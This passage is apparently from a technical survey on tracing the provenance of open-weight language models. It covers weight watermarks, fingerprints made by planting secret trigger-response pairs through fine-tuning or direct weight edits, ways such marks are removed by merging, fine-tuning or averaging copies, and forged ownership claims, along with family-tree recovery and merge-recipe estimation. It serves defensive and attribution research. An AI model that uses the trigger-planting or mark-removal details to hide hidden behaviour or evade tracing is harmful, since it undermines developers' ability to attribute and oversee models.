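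Block and colleagues designed the method to identify text, but an investigator can also use it to test a suspect model by having the model write many passages. The exact guarantee covers one passage and a random key. Tests of a hundred passages with the same key are not independent, because the passages' gradients may point in similar directions and all score high by the same coincidence. The investigator can account for this by scoring the same passages with 999 decoy keys. If the real key gives the highest total score, the p-value is 0.001.

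### How long a watermark in the output lasts

Most text watermarking methods change how a program chooses each token. In the KGW method, published in 2023, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to select part of the vocabulary, then raises the scores of those tokens. A detector counts how often they appear. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip the scoring change, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights by training the model to imitate watermarked output.

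*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) measured how well such marks survive changes to a model. The researchers marked Llama-2-7B, made altered versions of it, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages in which they detected the mark, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the marked model | KGW trained into the weights | GaussMark |
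|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half the weights pruned | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge with 90% of the unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

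Pruning and quantization are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, and they also preserve the watermark. Fine-tuning on general text damages the watermark most, probably because it retrains the model on the same kind of writing that the detector examines. The merges tested are harsher than most real ones, because once a developer has released only a marked model, the fine-tunes that people merge all carry the mark.

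Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is durable, which is fair if the aim is to label every passage. But a watermark too weak to identify a single passage could still identify the model that wrote it, because a test can combine many passages. If 5 of 100 independent passages would be expected to test positive by chance, the probability that 22 or more would do so is about four in a billion.

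More training on watermarked text helps somewhat. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on about 9 billion watermarked tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 further training steps on web text, they detected the mark in 84% of passages, compared with 73% after the shorter watermark training. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) addresses the other weak point, merging, by simulating merges during training. Its tests cover repeated merges, merges of several fine-tunes and three merging algorithms.

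### Secret prompts and planted answers

*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines a planted response as a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a trigger prompt and $y$ is the target. The tester sends $x$ to the suspect model and checks whether the answer begins with $y$.

Instructional Fingerprinting established this approach for language models in 2024. The developer fine-tunes the model to give a fixed answer to strange triggers, such as scrambled text in several languages, and mixes in ordinary dialogue to limit damage to the model. The strangeness keeps users from setting off the response by accident but also makes the triggers easy to filter. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the triggers' perplexity with a Llama 2 chat model and reported an average of 1,813, compared with 26 and 60 for two sets of ordinary prompts.

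FPEdit uses plain phrases with unlikely answers. One trigger is "TAXONOMIC GENUS", and its target is "SPRING". Ordinary fine-tuning on such pairs works poorly, so FPEdit edits a few feed-forward matrices directly. These matrices act a little like a lookup table. A matrix $W$ takes an internal vector $k$ for the input and returns $Wk$, which influences the next words. Let $k_*$ be the vector for the trigger and $v_*$ the output that would produce the target. For a single pair, a simplified version of the edit is

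$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{1 + \|k_*\|^2}$$

When $k_*$ is long, $\Delta k_*$ is almost the whole gap between the present output and the desired one. Unrelated inputs are unaffected because $\Delta$ maps any vector perpendicular to $k_*$ to zero. The full method also restricts the change to directions that ordinary text hardly uses and protects the pairs planted earlier. Planting ten pairs in Llama-2-7B took under two minutes on one GPU.

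Wang, Liu and colleagues then altered the marked models and sent each trigger ten times. The figures are the share of answers that began with the target, averaged over four models except for the merges, which used only Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the marked model | Instructional Fingerprinting | FPEdit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning on three instruction datasets | 88% | 98% |
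| LoRA fine-tuning on the same datasets | 81% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantization | 90% | 99.5% |
| 20% pruned | 91% | 90% |
| Merge with 20% Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31% | 99% |
| Merge with 30% Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25% | 58% |

FPEdit barely changed the average score on 20 benchmarks, while Instructional Fingerprinting moved several individual scores by more than two points.

FPEdit's developers ran the comparison, and their results for the older method, Instructional Fingerprinting, are lower than some others. Two other papers on rival methods found that it worked 100% of the time on unmodified models. The fine-tuning was also fairly light, with at most 156,000 training examples passing through the model, far less training than CodeLlama received. Casper and colleagues point out that the field has no standard tests for combinations of changes, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning.

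### False alarms from planted responses

Ten correct answers out of ten would be strong evidence. Whether three would be enough depends on how often an unrelated model gives the target answers. If it gives each one 0.1% of the time, independently, it will produce at least three in about one of every eight million tests. At 10%, that rises to about 7% of tests.

Wang, Liu and colleagues sent 1,000 ordinary prompts to each marked model, and none set off a planted response. This shows that users are unlikely to trigger the mark by accident, but it doesn't show whether models without the mark would also give the planted response to the real triggers. A developer can check this before release by sending the triggers to the unmarked original and to many unrelated models. These tests should run on the developer's own machines, since sending the triggers to an online service would disclose them.

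### Other ways to plant a response

*CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. For example, a user writes that they don't like drinking water, then writes in the next turn that they drank three bottles of it today. The model learns to answer such contradictions with a fixed phrase. Its training set also includes consistent conversations with the same opening, so the opening alone does not trigger the phrase. Because the model learns a rule instead of a list, the developer can write a new contradiction if an old one leaks. The planted response worked every time on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, even after 4-bit quantization. However, people also contradict themselves in real conversations, so accidental responses are more likely than with an obscure trigger phrase.

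Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, plant no particular answer. They fine-tune the model on 100 ordinary news texts, then check whether a suspect model has memorized them. A memorized text should be unusually likely compared with slightly altered versions of itself. For a text $x$ with altered versions $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the tester calculates

$$D(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(x_j)$$

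for the suspect model and subtracts the same quantity for a reference model trained on similar texts. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would give memorized texts the lowest scores.) On unmodified models, the method recognized 97% to 100% of the planted texts while wrongly flagging 5% of texts the models had not seen.

The test needs token probabilities, which many online services withhold. The news texts also came from public datasets, so another developer's model trained on the same datasets might appear to carry the mark. Private text would be a better choice.

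Methods from 2026 rely less on exact answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) argues that a system prompt or further training can easily disrupt an exact match, and it proposes a fingerprint that a tester can recover from the meaning of the answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organize its answers on certain subjects according to private templates, then tests for those structures statistically. It reports success in all 57 combinations of model and alteration, with no false positives among the unmarked models it tested. The alterations included distillation, in which another model is trained on the marked model's outputs. A match could therefore help a developer find such models, but it would not show that anyone copied the weights.

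### Marking versions and recipients

A developer can tell versions apart by marking each release with its own key. If version 2 started from the weights of version 1, it will usually carry both marks, while a copy of version 1 carries only the first.

A developer can usually make enough distinct marks. Suppose a developer uses 20 sign patterns of the kind described above and chooses, for each recipient, whether to add or subtract each one. This gives $2^{20}$, or just over a million, distinct copies. The total change is $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1\%$, or about 0.45% of the weights' size, and each pattern should still score close to $+10$ or $-10$. A thousand patterns would change the weights by about 3%, so loss of quality would eventually limit how many patterns the developer could use.

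A developer can mark a model without changing its outputs. According to Block and colleagues, Fernandez and colleagues did this by using a network's symmetries to make equivalent copies, for example by reordering the hidden units. A single feed-forward layer of Llama-2-7B has more than $10^{39{,}000}$ possible orders, and the developer could record which recipient got which. Fine-tuning and quantization normally preserve the order, but anyone can erase the mark by shuffling the units again.

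It is less clear how many planted prompt-response pairs a model can hold before they interfere with one another, because the FPEdit tests used only ten per model.

Recipients can also weaken their marks by averaging their copies. If each of ten recipients has a separate pattern with a score of 10, the average gives each pattern a score of about 1, which is too low to detect. The developer can make the patterns easier to detect by first subtracting the unmarked original, which leaves only the patterns and any later changes. If fine-tuning has changed the weights by 5%, a single recipient's pattern then scores about $0.001/0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 200$, and each of ten averaged patterns still scores about 20. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* describes a 2019 method that gives users codes designed to resist this kind of collusion.

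Marks unique to each recipient are useful when a developer shares a model privately or with a small group of testers before a wider release. They cannot help once everyone downloads the same public files.

### Disputes over who planted a mark

A developer who released a model without a mark can add one to the next version, but not to the copies other people have already downloaded. Investigators still need to compare weights and outputs to identify those copies.

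Testing for a mark may also expose it and make it useless for later tests. A service that logs its queries will have a record of the trigger and can block it next time. If a developer publishes a weight key to prove a claim, anyone can see exactly which pattern to subtract. Developers can plant several independent marks and reveal one per dispute, or let an examiner whom both sides trust run the test privately.

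False claims of authorship are harder to deal with, because someone can download a model, add their own mark and claim to have made it. If the real developer marked the model first, the disputed copy contains both marks. The developer can produce an earlier copy without the rival's mark, whereas the rival's earliest copy will normally contain the developer's.

A rival can also invent a key for a model they never changed. They only have to set each $k_i$ to the sign of the corresponding weight. Every product $k_i w_i$ is then positive, and for normally distributed weights the score is

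$$S = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \approx 0.8\sqrt{n}$$

With 100 million weights, that is about 8,000, compared with 10 for the genuine key. Planted responses have the same weakness, because an odd answer to a secret prompt does not prove that anyone planted it. ProFlingo, a method from 2024, searches for prompts that make an unmodified model behave oddly, and Xu and colleagues found that its prompts worked every time on the original Llama-2-7B.

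Wang, Liu and colleagues require triggers to be registered in advance, which addresses this if nobody can alter the date. A dated commitment could work as follows:

1. The developer picks a short random seed and generates the key from it with a public procedure.
2. After marking the model, they hash the seed together with the hash of the marked weights.
3. They publish this combined hash in a public log, such as the one Sigstore runs, before releasing the model.
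4. In a dispute, they reveal the seed. Anyone can recompute the hash, generate the key and repeat the test.

The log entry does not reveal the seed, because nobody can recover it from the hash. The public procedure prevents a rival from fitting a key to the weights, since they would have to try about $10^{23}$ seeds to find one that scored 10 by chance. For planted responses, the developer would commit to the list of triggers and targets instead.

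A commitment made after the release is much weaker, because by then anyone could have downloaded the model and marked it. Even a commitment made before the release shows only that the claimant had the marked model by that date. A company that fine-tuned another developer's weights could honestly mark and register the result, and the mark would not identify whose weights the company started from.

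### Provenance methods in developers' reports

Published reports give little sign that developers plant marks in open-weight models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of six image and video generators and ten language and multimodal model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. They chose the ten families for their high download counts in October 2025. None of the 16 reports mentioned model provenance methods, which in this survey meant watermarks, ways of inferring a model's ancestry and proofs of training. That definition does not include signatures such as NVIDIA's and IBM's.

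Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not mean that a developer has done nothing. This applies especially to planted marks, since a developer may keep a mark secret from people who might remove it. But outside investigators can't use an unannounced mark, because they don't have the key and have no reason to ask the developer to test for it.

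## Recovering family trees and merge recipes

Few developers disclose identifying marks in their models, so anyone mapping a whole repository has to work from the weights, configuration files and upload dates. Comparing two models can show that they share an origin, but a family tree also has to show which of many related models is the direct parent, and which came first.

### How MoTHer builds a tree

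Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, describe a method called MoTHer. It takes a collection of models with the same architecture and works in four steps:

1. *Measure distances.* For every pair of models, it calculates the Euclidean distance between corresponding layers and averages over the layers. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-child steps between two models.
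2. *Group the models into families.* Models whose weights are far apart go into separate groups, and each group gets its own tree.
3. *Guess the direction of each link.* The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so this step needs a different measurement, called kurtosis.
4. *Choose the best tree.* The method looks for the set of parent-child links that joins all the models in a group at the lowest total cost.

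For LoRA fine-tunes, the first step instead uses the rank of the difference between two models' weights. A rank-16 fine-tune differs from its parent by a matrix of rank 16 at most, while two such fine-tunes of the same parent can differ by a matrix of rank 32.

Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are. For the weights $w$ of one layer, with average $\mu$, it is

$$k = \frac{E[(w-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(w-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

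where $E$ stands for the average over the layer. Ten weights split evenly between −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Changing one of them to −3 and another to 3, so that the average stays at zero, raises it to 2.5. MoTHer adds up the kurtosis of a model's layers to get one score.

Horwitz and colleagues found that this score rises almost steadily while a model trains on broad data and falls while it trains on a narrow task. In a family of ordinary fine-tunes, the model with the higher score is therefore probably the parent. The researchers suggest that broad data requires more varied weights, but they did not test this.

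The last step gives every possible arrow from a model $i$ to a model $j$ a cost:

$$M_{ij} = D_{ij} + \lambda\, s_{ij}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the arrow contradicts the kurtosis scores and 0 if it agrees. The penalty $\lambda$ is 0.3 times the average distance. The standard Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree with the smallest sum of distances and penalties, without listing every possible tree.

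### An example with three models

Suppose the distance between models A and B is 2, between B and C is 3, and between A and C is 4. The kurtosis scores of A, B and C are 9, 7 and 6. A fourth model, D, is 50 away from each of them, so the grouping step sets it aside as unrelated.

The average distance is 2 if one counts each model's distance to itself as zero, which makes the penalty 0.6. The arrows then have these costs:

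| Parent | Child A | Child B | Child C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2.6 | – | 3 |
| C | 4.6 | 3.6 | – |

Three models can form nine different directed trees. The tree that runs from A to B to C has the best (lowest) score, 5. Making B the parent of both A and C gives a score of 5.6.

The margin is small, and it depends entirely on the kurtosis. If B's score were 10 instead of 7, the arrow from B to A would have an edge weight of 2, and the reverse arrow would have 2.6. The tree with the lowest total edge weight would then have B as the parent of both, even though the distances had not changed.

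### Where the direction signal fails

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on more than 500 models they had trained for the purpose, nearly all of them image models. The models were in several separate collections, so MoTHer never sorted them all at once. Four of the collections had 105 models each, in five families descended from unrelated models of the same architecture. A link counted as correct only if MoTHer identified both the right pair of models and which one was the parent.

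| Collection | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tunes of different ranks | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tunes of the same rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tunes | 94% |
| LoRA and full fine-tunes mixed | 83% or 90% |
| One family of 121 models in five generations | 79% |

The paper gives two figures for the mixed collection, but 90% seems more likely because each of the collection's five families scored 90%. The grouping step made no mistakes in the four collections, although the researchers gave it the number of families.

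Wrong kurtosis scores caused the errors among the full fine-tunes, where two of the five families reached only 85%. To investigate, the researchers fine-tuned image models at nine learning rates. The score fell steadily in every run that learned the task, but not at the two highest learning rates, where the models ended up less than 20% accurate. Even in successful runs, the score became noisy once the model had stopped improving, so two checkpoints from late in the same run may be hard to put in order.

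A bigger limitation is that the user must specify whether each model's training was broad or narrow, because the score has opposite meanings in the two cases. For five versions of Stable Diffusion, the researchers chose "broad", and MoTHer recovered three of the four links. It placed version 1.4 below version 1.3 although the two are siblings, an error that came from the distance, not the direction. The right setting is less obvious for a model like CodeLlama, whose further training was long but mostly on a single subject.

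Altering the weights reduced accuracy less. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 89% to 85% when the researchers set 90% of every model's weights to zero, and by less than one point when they quantized half of the models.

### What the Model Atlas adds

Real repositories contain re-uploads, quantized copies and merges, which MoTHer's test collections mostly lacked. Two of MoTHer's developers, Horwitz and Hoshen, also worked on the Model Atlas. The current version of the Atlas paper, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), uses upload dates instead of the kurtosis signal to identify the parent. The parent was older in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented links on the Hub.

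The new method processes models from oldest to newest. It never treats an exact duplicate as a parent, because the duplicate and the original are the same distance from any other model, and the method could otherwise pick either one. It also never treats a quantized copy as a parent, and 99.41% of quantized copies have no documented children.

Another rule distinguishes two patterns that produce similar distances. A training run that saves a checkpoint every day creates a chain, in which each checkpoint is the parent of the next. A developer who fine-tunes one model with 20 different settings creates a fan, in which all 20 models share a parent but may be closer to each other than to it. In a chain, models with similar weights also have similar dates. The method therefore checks whether distance and time are correlated among a model's five nearest neighbours. If they are, it links the model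 to the nearest earlier one. Otherwise, it links the model to the oldest of the five.

Horwitz and colleagues tested both methods on three families from the Hub:

| Family | MoTHer | Model Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

MoTHer scores far lower here than on its own test collections. The rule about quantized copies matters most for Llama, where accuracy drops to 37% without it.

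The test families were smaller than the real ones because the researchers, to limit downloads, kept at most three childless models per parent. On the Hub, 79% of models belong to a group of childless siblings. The answers treated as correct came mostly from unchecked `base_model` labels. If a developer deletes a repository and uploads the model again, the model gets a new date, which can make an ancestor look younger than its descendants.

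The map shows that practices differ widely between communities. In a documented portion of 63,000 models, the largest family of language models contained almost a third of the total. Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models, and fewer than 0.15% of the vision models were quantized. Image generators increasingly came as adapters, which made up about half of the models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the great majority of those derived from the newer Flux.

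### Filling in missing metadata

Once a model's place in the family tree is known, its relatives can help fill in missing metadata. Horwitz and colleagues predicted a model's licence by taking the most common licence among its childless siblings. This was right 85% of the time, compared with 49% for guessing the most common licence overall.

This doesn't work for a model with no known relatives. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* describes SemFin, which infers missing metadata from the tags on the model's page and the names, but not the values, of the settings in config.json. For example, a setting called `quantization_config.bits` suggests a quantized model whether its value is 4 or 8. The researchers trained a classifier on 298,527 language models and tested it on another 16,579.

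| Field | SemFin | Siblings' vote, where there was one | Siblings' vote, counting no answer as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% | 68.4% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 65.3% | 54.4% |
| How the derivative was made | 83.2% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Model type | 97.7% | 98.2% | 81.9% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% | 79.2% |

The largest improvements the paper claims for SemFin are over baselines like the one in the last column. Where a vote among siblings was possible, SemFin was clearly better for three fields and slightly worse for the other two.

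Its accuracy on undocumented models may be lower, since every model in the test had all five fields filled in. The correct answers for how a derivative was made came from a keyword search of names, tags and model cards for words such as "merged" or "4bit", so the 83.2% measures agreement with that search.

SemFin takes the declared links between models and their parents as given and labels them, for example as fine-tuning or quantization. It does not find parents itself. Its predictions raised the number of chains with a label on every step from 31,795 to 131,788. Errors accumulate along these chains. If SemFin predicts the licences of three models in a row and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 41% of the time.

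### Why merges do not fit in a tree

A merged model has at least two parents, but a tree allows each model at most one, so a method that outputs a tree has to leave out at least one true parent. The Model Atlas allows a model to have several parents, but it reads a merge's parents from the model card rather than inferring them from the weights. Popular merging programs fill in this part of the card automatically.

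In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues identified the parents of merged models from their weights. They averaged each pair of three unrelated image models, fine-tuned the results and calculated the cosine similarity to each possible parent. The two true parents always scored highest, but the cosines did not show the mixing proportions. One equal mixture had a cosine of 0.976 with its first parent and only 0.192 with its second, probably because the first parent's weights were larger.

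Most language model merges are harder to analyse because they combine fine-tunes of the same base. All the cosines are therefore close to 1, as with EvoLLM-JP-7B and its three parents.

### Deriving the recipe

Bin Adil and Aamir added a tool to modelDNA that estimates how much each parent contributed. It relies on the fact that common merging methods produce tensors close to a weighted sum of the parents' tensors. For a weighted average this is true by definition. Another method, task arithmetic, starts from a base $B$ and adds a multiple $\lambda_i$ of each fine-tune's changes:

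$$W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B) = \Big(1 - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big)B + \sum_i \lambda_i W_i$$

This is also a weighted sum, and its weights add up to one if the base is included. modelDNA samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so the samples follow the same rule as the full tensors. If $y$ is the merge's sample and $x_0, x_1, \dots$ are the candidates' samples, then

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

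Since the shares $\alpha_i$ add up to one, the first share is $\alpha_0 = 1 - \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i$. Substituting this and moving $x_0$ to the left gives

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i (x_i - x_0)$$

If $x_0$ is the shared base, each difference on the right is what one fine-tuning run changed. Two separate runs usually change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so an ordinary least-squares fit can separate their contributions.

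Bin Adil and Aamir say that fitting the original samples without the constraint produces noise, because the samples are almost parallel. This probably overstates the constraint's effect, because in exact arithmetic both fits would give almost the same shares if the changes are perpendicular to the base. In practice, subtracting the base first helps by keeping rounding errors in the large shared part from swamping the small differences.

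For example, take three weights from a base and two fine-tunes:

| Model | Weights | Difference from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (10, 20, 30) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Parent 1 | (11, 20, 29) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Parent 2 | (10, 22, 30) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Merge | (10.6, 20.8, 29.4) | (0.6, 0.8, −0.6) |

The two parents have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their differences from the base are perpendicular. Each share can therefore be calculated separately, by multiplying the merge's difference by the parent's and dividing by the parent's squared length:

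$$\alpha_1 = \frac{0.6 \times 1 + (-0.6) \times (-1)}{2} = 0.6, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{0.8 \times 2}{4} = 0.4$$

The base's share is $1 - 0.6 - 0.4 = 0$, so the merge is 60% Parent 1 and 40% Parent 2.

### When to call it a merge

A fit always returns some shares, even for a model that isn't a merge. modelDNA therefore also calculates what fraction of the best single candidate's error the mixture removes. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune whose siblings are the candidates scores about 0.25. The tool reports a merge only if the score is 0.30 or above.

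The 0.25 has a geometric explanation. Suppose three fine-tunes each differ from their base by a change of length 1, and the changes are perpendicular. The squared distance between any two of them is 2. The midpoint between two has a squared distance of 1.5 from the third, because averaging two fine-tunes gives a point closer to their common base. The mixture therefore removes a quarter of the squared error even though the third model is not a merge of the other two.

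With three sibling candidates instead of two, the same calculation gives 0.33, which is above the threshold. Including the base among the candidates prevents this false alarm, because no mixture of the siblings fits better than the base alone.

### Three tests on published models

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on two merges with published recipes and on a fine-tune of one of them.

*NeuralPipe-7B-slerp* combines two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B using slerp, which interpolates between them along an arc instead of a straight line. The two paths are almost the same when the parents are this similar. The recipe varies the proportions from layer to layer, in opposite directions for the attention and feed-forward parts. The estimated shares had a correlation with the published ones of 0.999 in the attention layers, where they were never off by more than 0.048, and 0.970 in the feed-forward layers.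 The main feed-forward error was in the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical and no method could determine their shares. The tool reported a merge because the estimated mixture's error was 78% lower than the best single parent's.

*Monarch-7B* combines three fine-tunes with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with errors of at most 0.011. This is not a very demanding test, since guessing a third for each parent would have been off by at most 0.033.

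The tool did not report Monarch-7B as a merge, because the mixture removed only 21.9% of the error, and it labeled the result ambiguous. The reduction was small partly because the merging method, DARE, randomly kept 60% of each parent's changes and divided them by 0.6 to compensate for the discarded ones. This preserves the average but adds noise about 80% as large as the changes. Two of the parents' changes also had a correlation of 0.987, which makes their contributions hard to tell apart.

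AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When given Monarch-7B and two decoys as candidates, the tool assigned Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 and correctly reported a single parent.

### When the true parent is missing

The tool can assign shares of a model only to the candidates it is given. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not Monarch-7B, it assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44. The score was too low for the tool to report a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares could have mistaken them for a merge recipe.

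The score does not always prevent this mistake. If Parent 2 is missing from the three-weight example, the fit assigns 0.6 to Parent 1 and 0.4 to the base. The error of this mixture is a third lower than Parent 1's, which is enough to pass the threshold, so the tool would report a merge of Parent 1 with the base. Parent 1's share is correct, but the investigator would have no sign that a second fine-tune was involved.

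The tool warns the user when two candidates' changes have a correlation above 0.95. It rejects merges that add or remove layers.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Testing a few candidates is cheap, but the number of pairs in a collection grows with the square of its size. For $n$ models, there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. The 55 models in modelDNA's public family tree form 1,485. The 2,942,466 models that Erfan and colleagues counted on the Hub form about 4.3 trillion.

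Horwitz and colleagues computed the distances between 10,000 simulated models in about five minutes on a CPU and 35 seconds on a GPU. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, the whole Hub would take about 300 days on that CPU or 35 days on the GPU, not counting the downloads. Storing every distance as a four-byte number would take 17 terabytes.

The Model Atlas uses only 100 randomly chosen neurons per model, which barely affects accuracy. This reduces the computation needed for each comparison, but not the number of pairs to compare. Once the distances are known, its rules take time proportional to $n^2$, while MoTHer's search for the best tree typically takes time proportional to $n^3$.

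Grouping the models first reduces the number of pairs to compare. Of the 1,485 pairs in modelDNA's tree, only 475 had matching layer counts, so the tool could skip about two-thirds of the comparisons. Splitting a collection into $g$ equal groups divides the number of pairs by about $g$, but real groups are very unequal. The largest language model family on the Atlas map contained almost a third of the models, so pairs within that family make up about a ninth of all pairs.

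Checking each model against an index of known originals saves more work. Comparing every model on the Hub with the 33,870 originals in the Model Atlas would take about 100 billion comparisons, 43 times fewer than comparing all pairs. Using modelDNA's 37 reference models instead would take 109 million, or 40,000 times fewer than all pairs. This identifies a model's family, but finding its immediate parent still requires comparisons within the family. Within a family, the Atlas method needs only each model's five nearest neighbours, so a search index that finds close matches without checking every model could replace the full table of distances.

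Each shortcut can miss related models. Grouping by layer count separates SOLAR-10.7B from Mistral-7B, and a small index cannot identify a family if it doesn't include the family's original model.

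## Screening cheaply, then confirming

Looking up a hash takes almost no time but misses every altered copy. Comparing full weights catches most altered copies but can mean downloading 15 gigabytes per model. Someone with many models to check can run a quick test (the screen) on all of them, then a stricter test (the confirmation) only on those the screen flags.

### From a hash to the documents

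A full investigation goes through five steps, each slower than the one before:

1. *Look up the hash.* The investigator compares the SHA-256 hash of each weight file with the hashes of known models. SHA-Index, a community project, collects these hashes from across the Hub. It reads them from pointer files, small text files that stand in for the large ones, so it downloads no weights. A match identifies an unchanged copy, and the search can stop there.
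2. *Check the structure.* The configuration and the file headers give the number of layers and the shape of every tensor. The investigator sets aside reference models whose shapes rule out a direct comparison.
3. *Compare a sample of the weights.* A few hundred megabytes are enough to tell most derivatives from unrelated models.
4. *Run a stricter test on the candidates.* This usually needs both models in full. Matching hidden units, as Zhu and colleagues do, is a good choice because it gives a p-value.
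5. *Review the documents.* A person reads the model cards, release dates and upload history, and asks the developer for an explanation.

The models set aside in the second step may still include the true parent, because a parent can have a different number of layers from its descendant, as with SOLAR-10.7B. They belong on a separate list, to be checked with methods that can match up layers.

If a model runs behind an online service, the first four steps are impossible, but screening may still work. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (2026), Kim and Lee tested 182 model variants from six families using only the log-probability a service returns for each token. Their score separated descendants of a known model from other models of the same family with an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen related model scores above a randomly chosen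 unrelated one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score could not identify which derivative the service was running, and they recommend it only for screening.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is an open-source program that combines a structural check with a comparison of weights. A user can compare two models or scan one against stored fingerprints of about 150 base models.

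A scan starts by discarding reference models of a very different size. It sorts models into four groups: up to 1 billion weights, 1 to 10 billion, 10 to 40 billion, and over 40 billion. It keeps only candidates from the scanned model's group and the groups next to it. If someone pruned a 70-billion-weight model down to 8 billion, the scan would not compare the result with its parent.

Next, the program compares the settings in the two models' config.json files and assigns the pair to one of three tiers:

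- *Tier 1:* a hash of the architecture settings is identical.
- *Tier 2:* a coarser hash, which identifies the family, is identical and the dimensions agree.
- *Tier 3:* neither of these applies, and the program gives partial credit for similarities in 11 groups of settings.

For pairs in Tier 3, the final score comes from the weights. The program calculates five signals:

- *Embedding anchors.* It takes the embeddings of selected tokens, calculates the cosine between every two of them within each model, and correlates the two tables of cosines. Reordering the hidden dimension does not affect this signal.
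- *Embedding norms.* It compares histograms of the lengths of the embedding rows.
- *Normalization layers.* It joins the scale factors of these layers into one list and calculates the cosine between the two models' lists.
- *Layer energy.* It calculates the norm of each layer's weights and correlates the curves across the layers, much as the Pangu analysis did with standard deviations.
- *Layer statistics.* It summarizes each layer in a short list of statistics and averages the cosines between corresponding layers.

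Cisco's announcement describes the last signal as a direct comparison of weight values, in which independently trained models would show almost no correlation. If the program instead compares summary statistics, as its documentation describes, unrelated models could score well above zero. They could also score well above zero when their normalization layers are compared, because the scale factors in those layers are mostly positive in every model.

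The identity score is a weighted average of the five signals. The program reports a "High-Confidence Match" for scores above 0.75, a "Weak Match" for scores from 0.65 to 0.75, and no match for lower scores. It also displays tokenizer similarity but doesn't use it in the decision, because independent developers often use the same tokenizer. For example, StableLM and Pythia both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer.

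### Does the same architecture settle the matter?

For pairs in Tiers 1 and 2, the program treats the score from the settings as final and reports a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights. But a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently, as Cisco acknowledges in its announcement. A few paragraphs later, Cisco nevertheless defends the program's approach by saying that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related".

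If a shared architecture were enough for a confirmed match, Cisco's program should have reported one for OpenLLaMA and Llama 2. Cisco's announcement says the two models have the same architecture and that the program correctly classified them as unrelated. Cisco's post about the Model Provenance Constitution also uses them as its example of independent training with a shared architecture.

The most likely explanation is that "same architecture" and "identical specifications" mean different things here. The configuration file of a 7-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model on Hugging Face lists 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 11,008 feed-forward units, the same as Llama-2-7B. But its maximum context is 2,048 tokens, half of Llama 2's 4,096. If the hash in Tier 1 includes the context length, the pair fails that test. It is less clear why the pair would also fail Tier 2, since the dimensions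 agree. The benchmark may have used the identity score alone, without the tiers.

Either way, the correct result for this pair does not support the rule. If a different context length kept the two models out of the first two tiers, the program got the right answer because of a setting unrelated to ancestry. A harder test would compare OpenLLaMA with the first LLaMA, which it was designed to reproduce and which also has a context of 2,048 tokens. Under the documented rules, a pair with matching settings would get a "Confirmed Match" without needing evidence from the weights. Zhu and colleagues' collection of Llama-7B models contains 141 unrelated pairs that could also be tested.

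The rule is most unfair to developers who train a model from scratch using a popular design, because their settings look exactly like those of a fine-tune.

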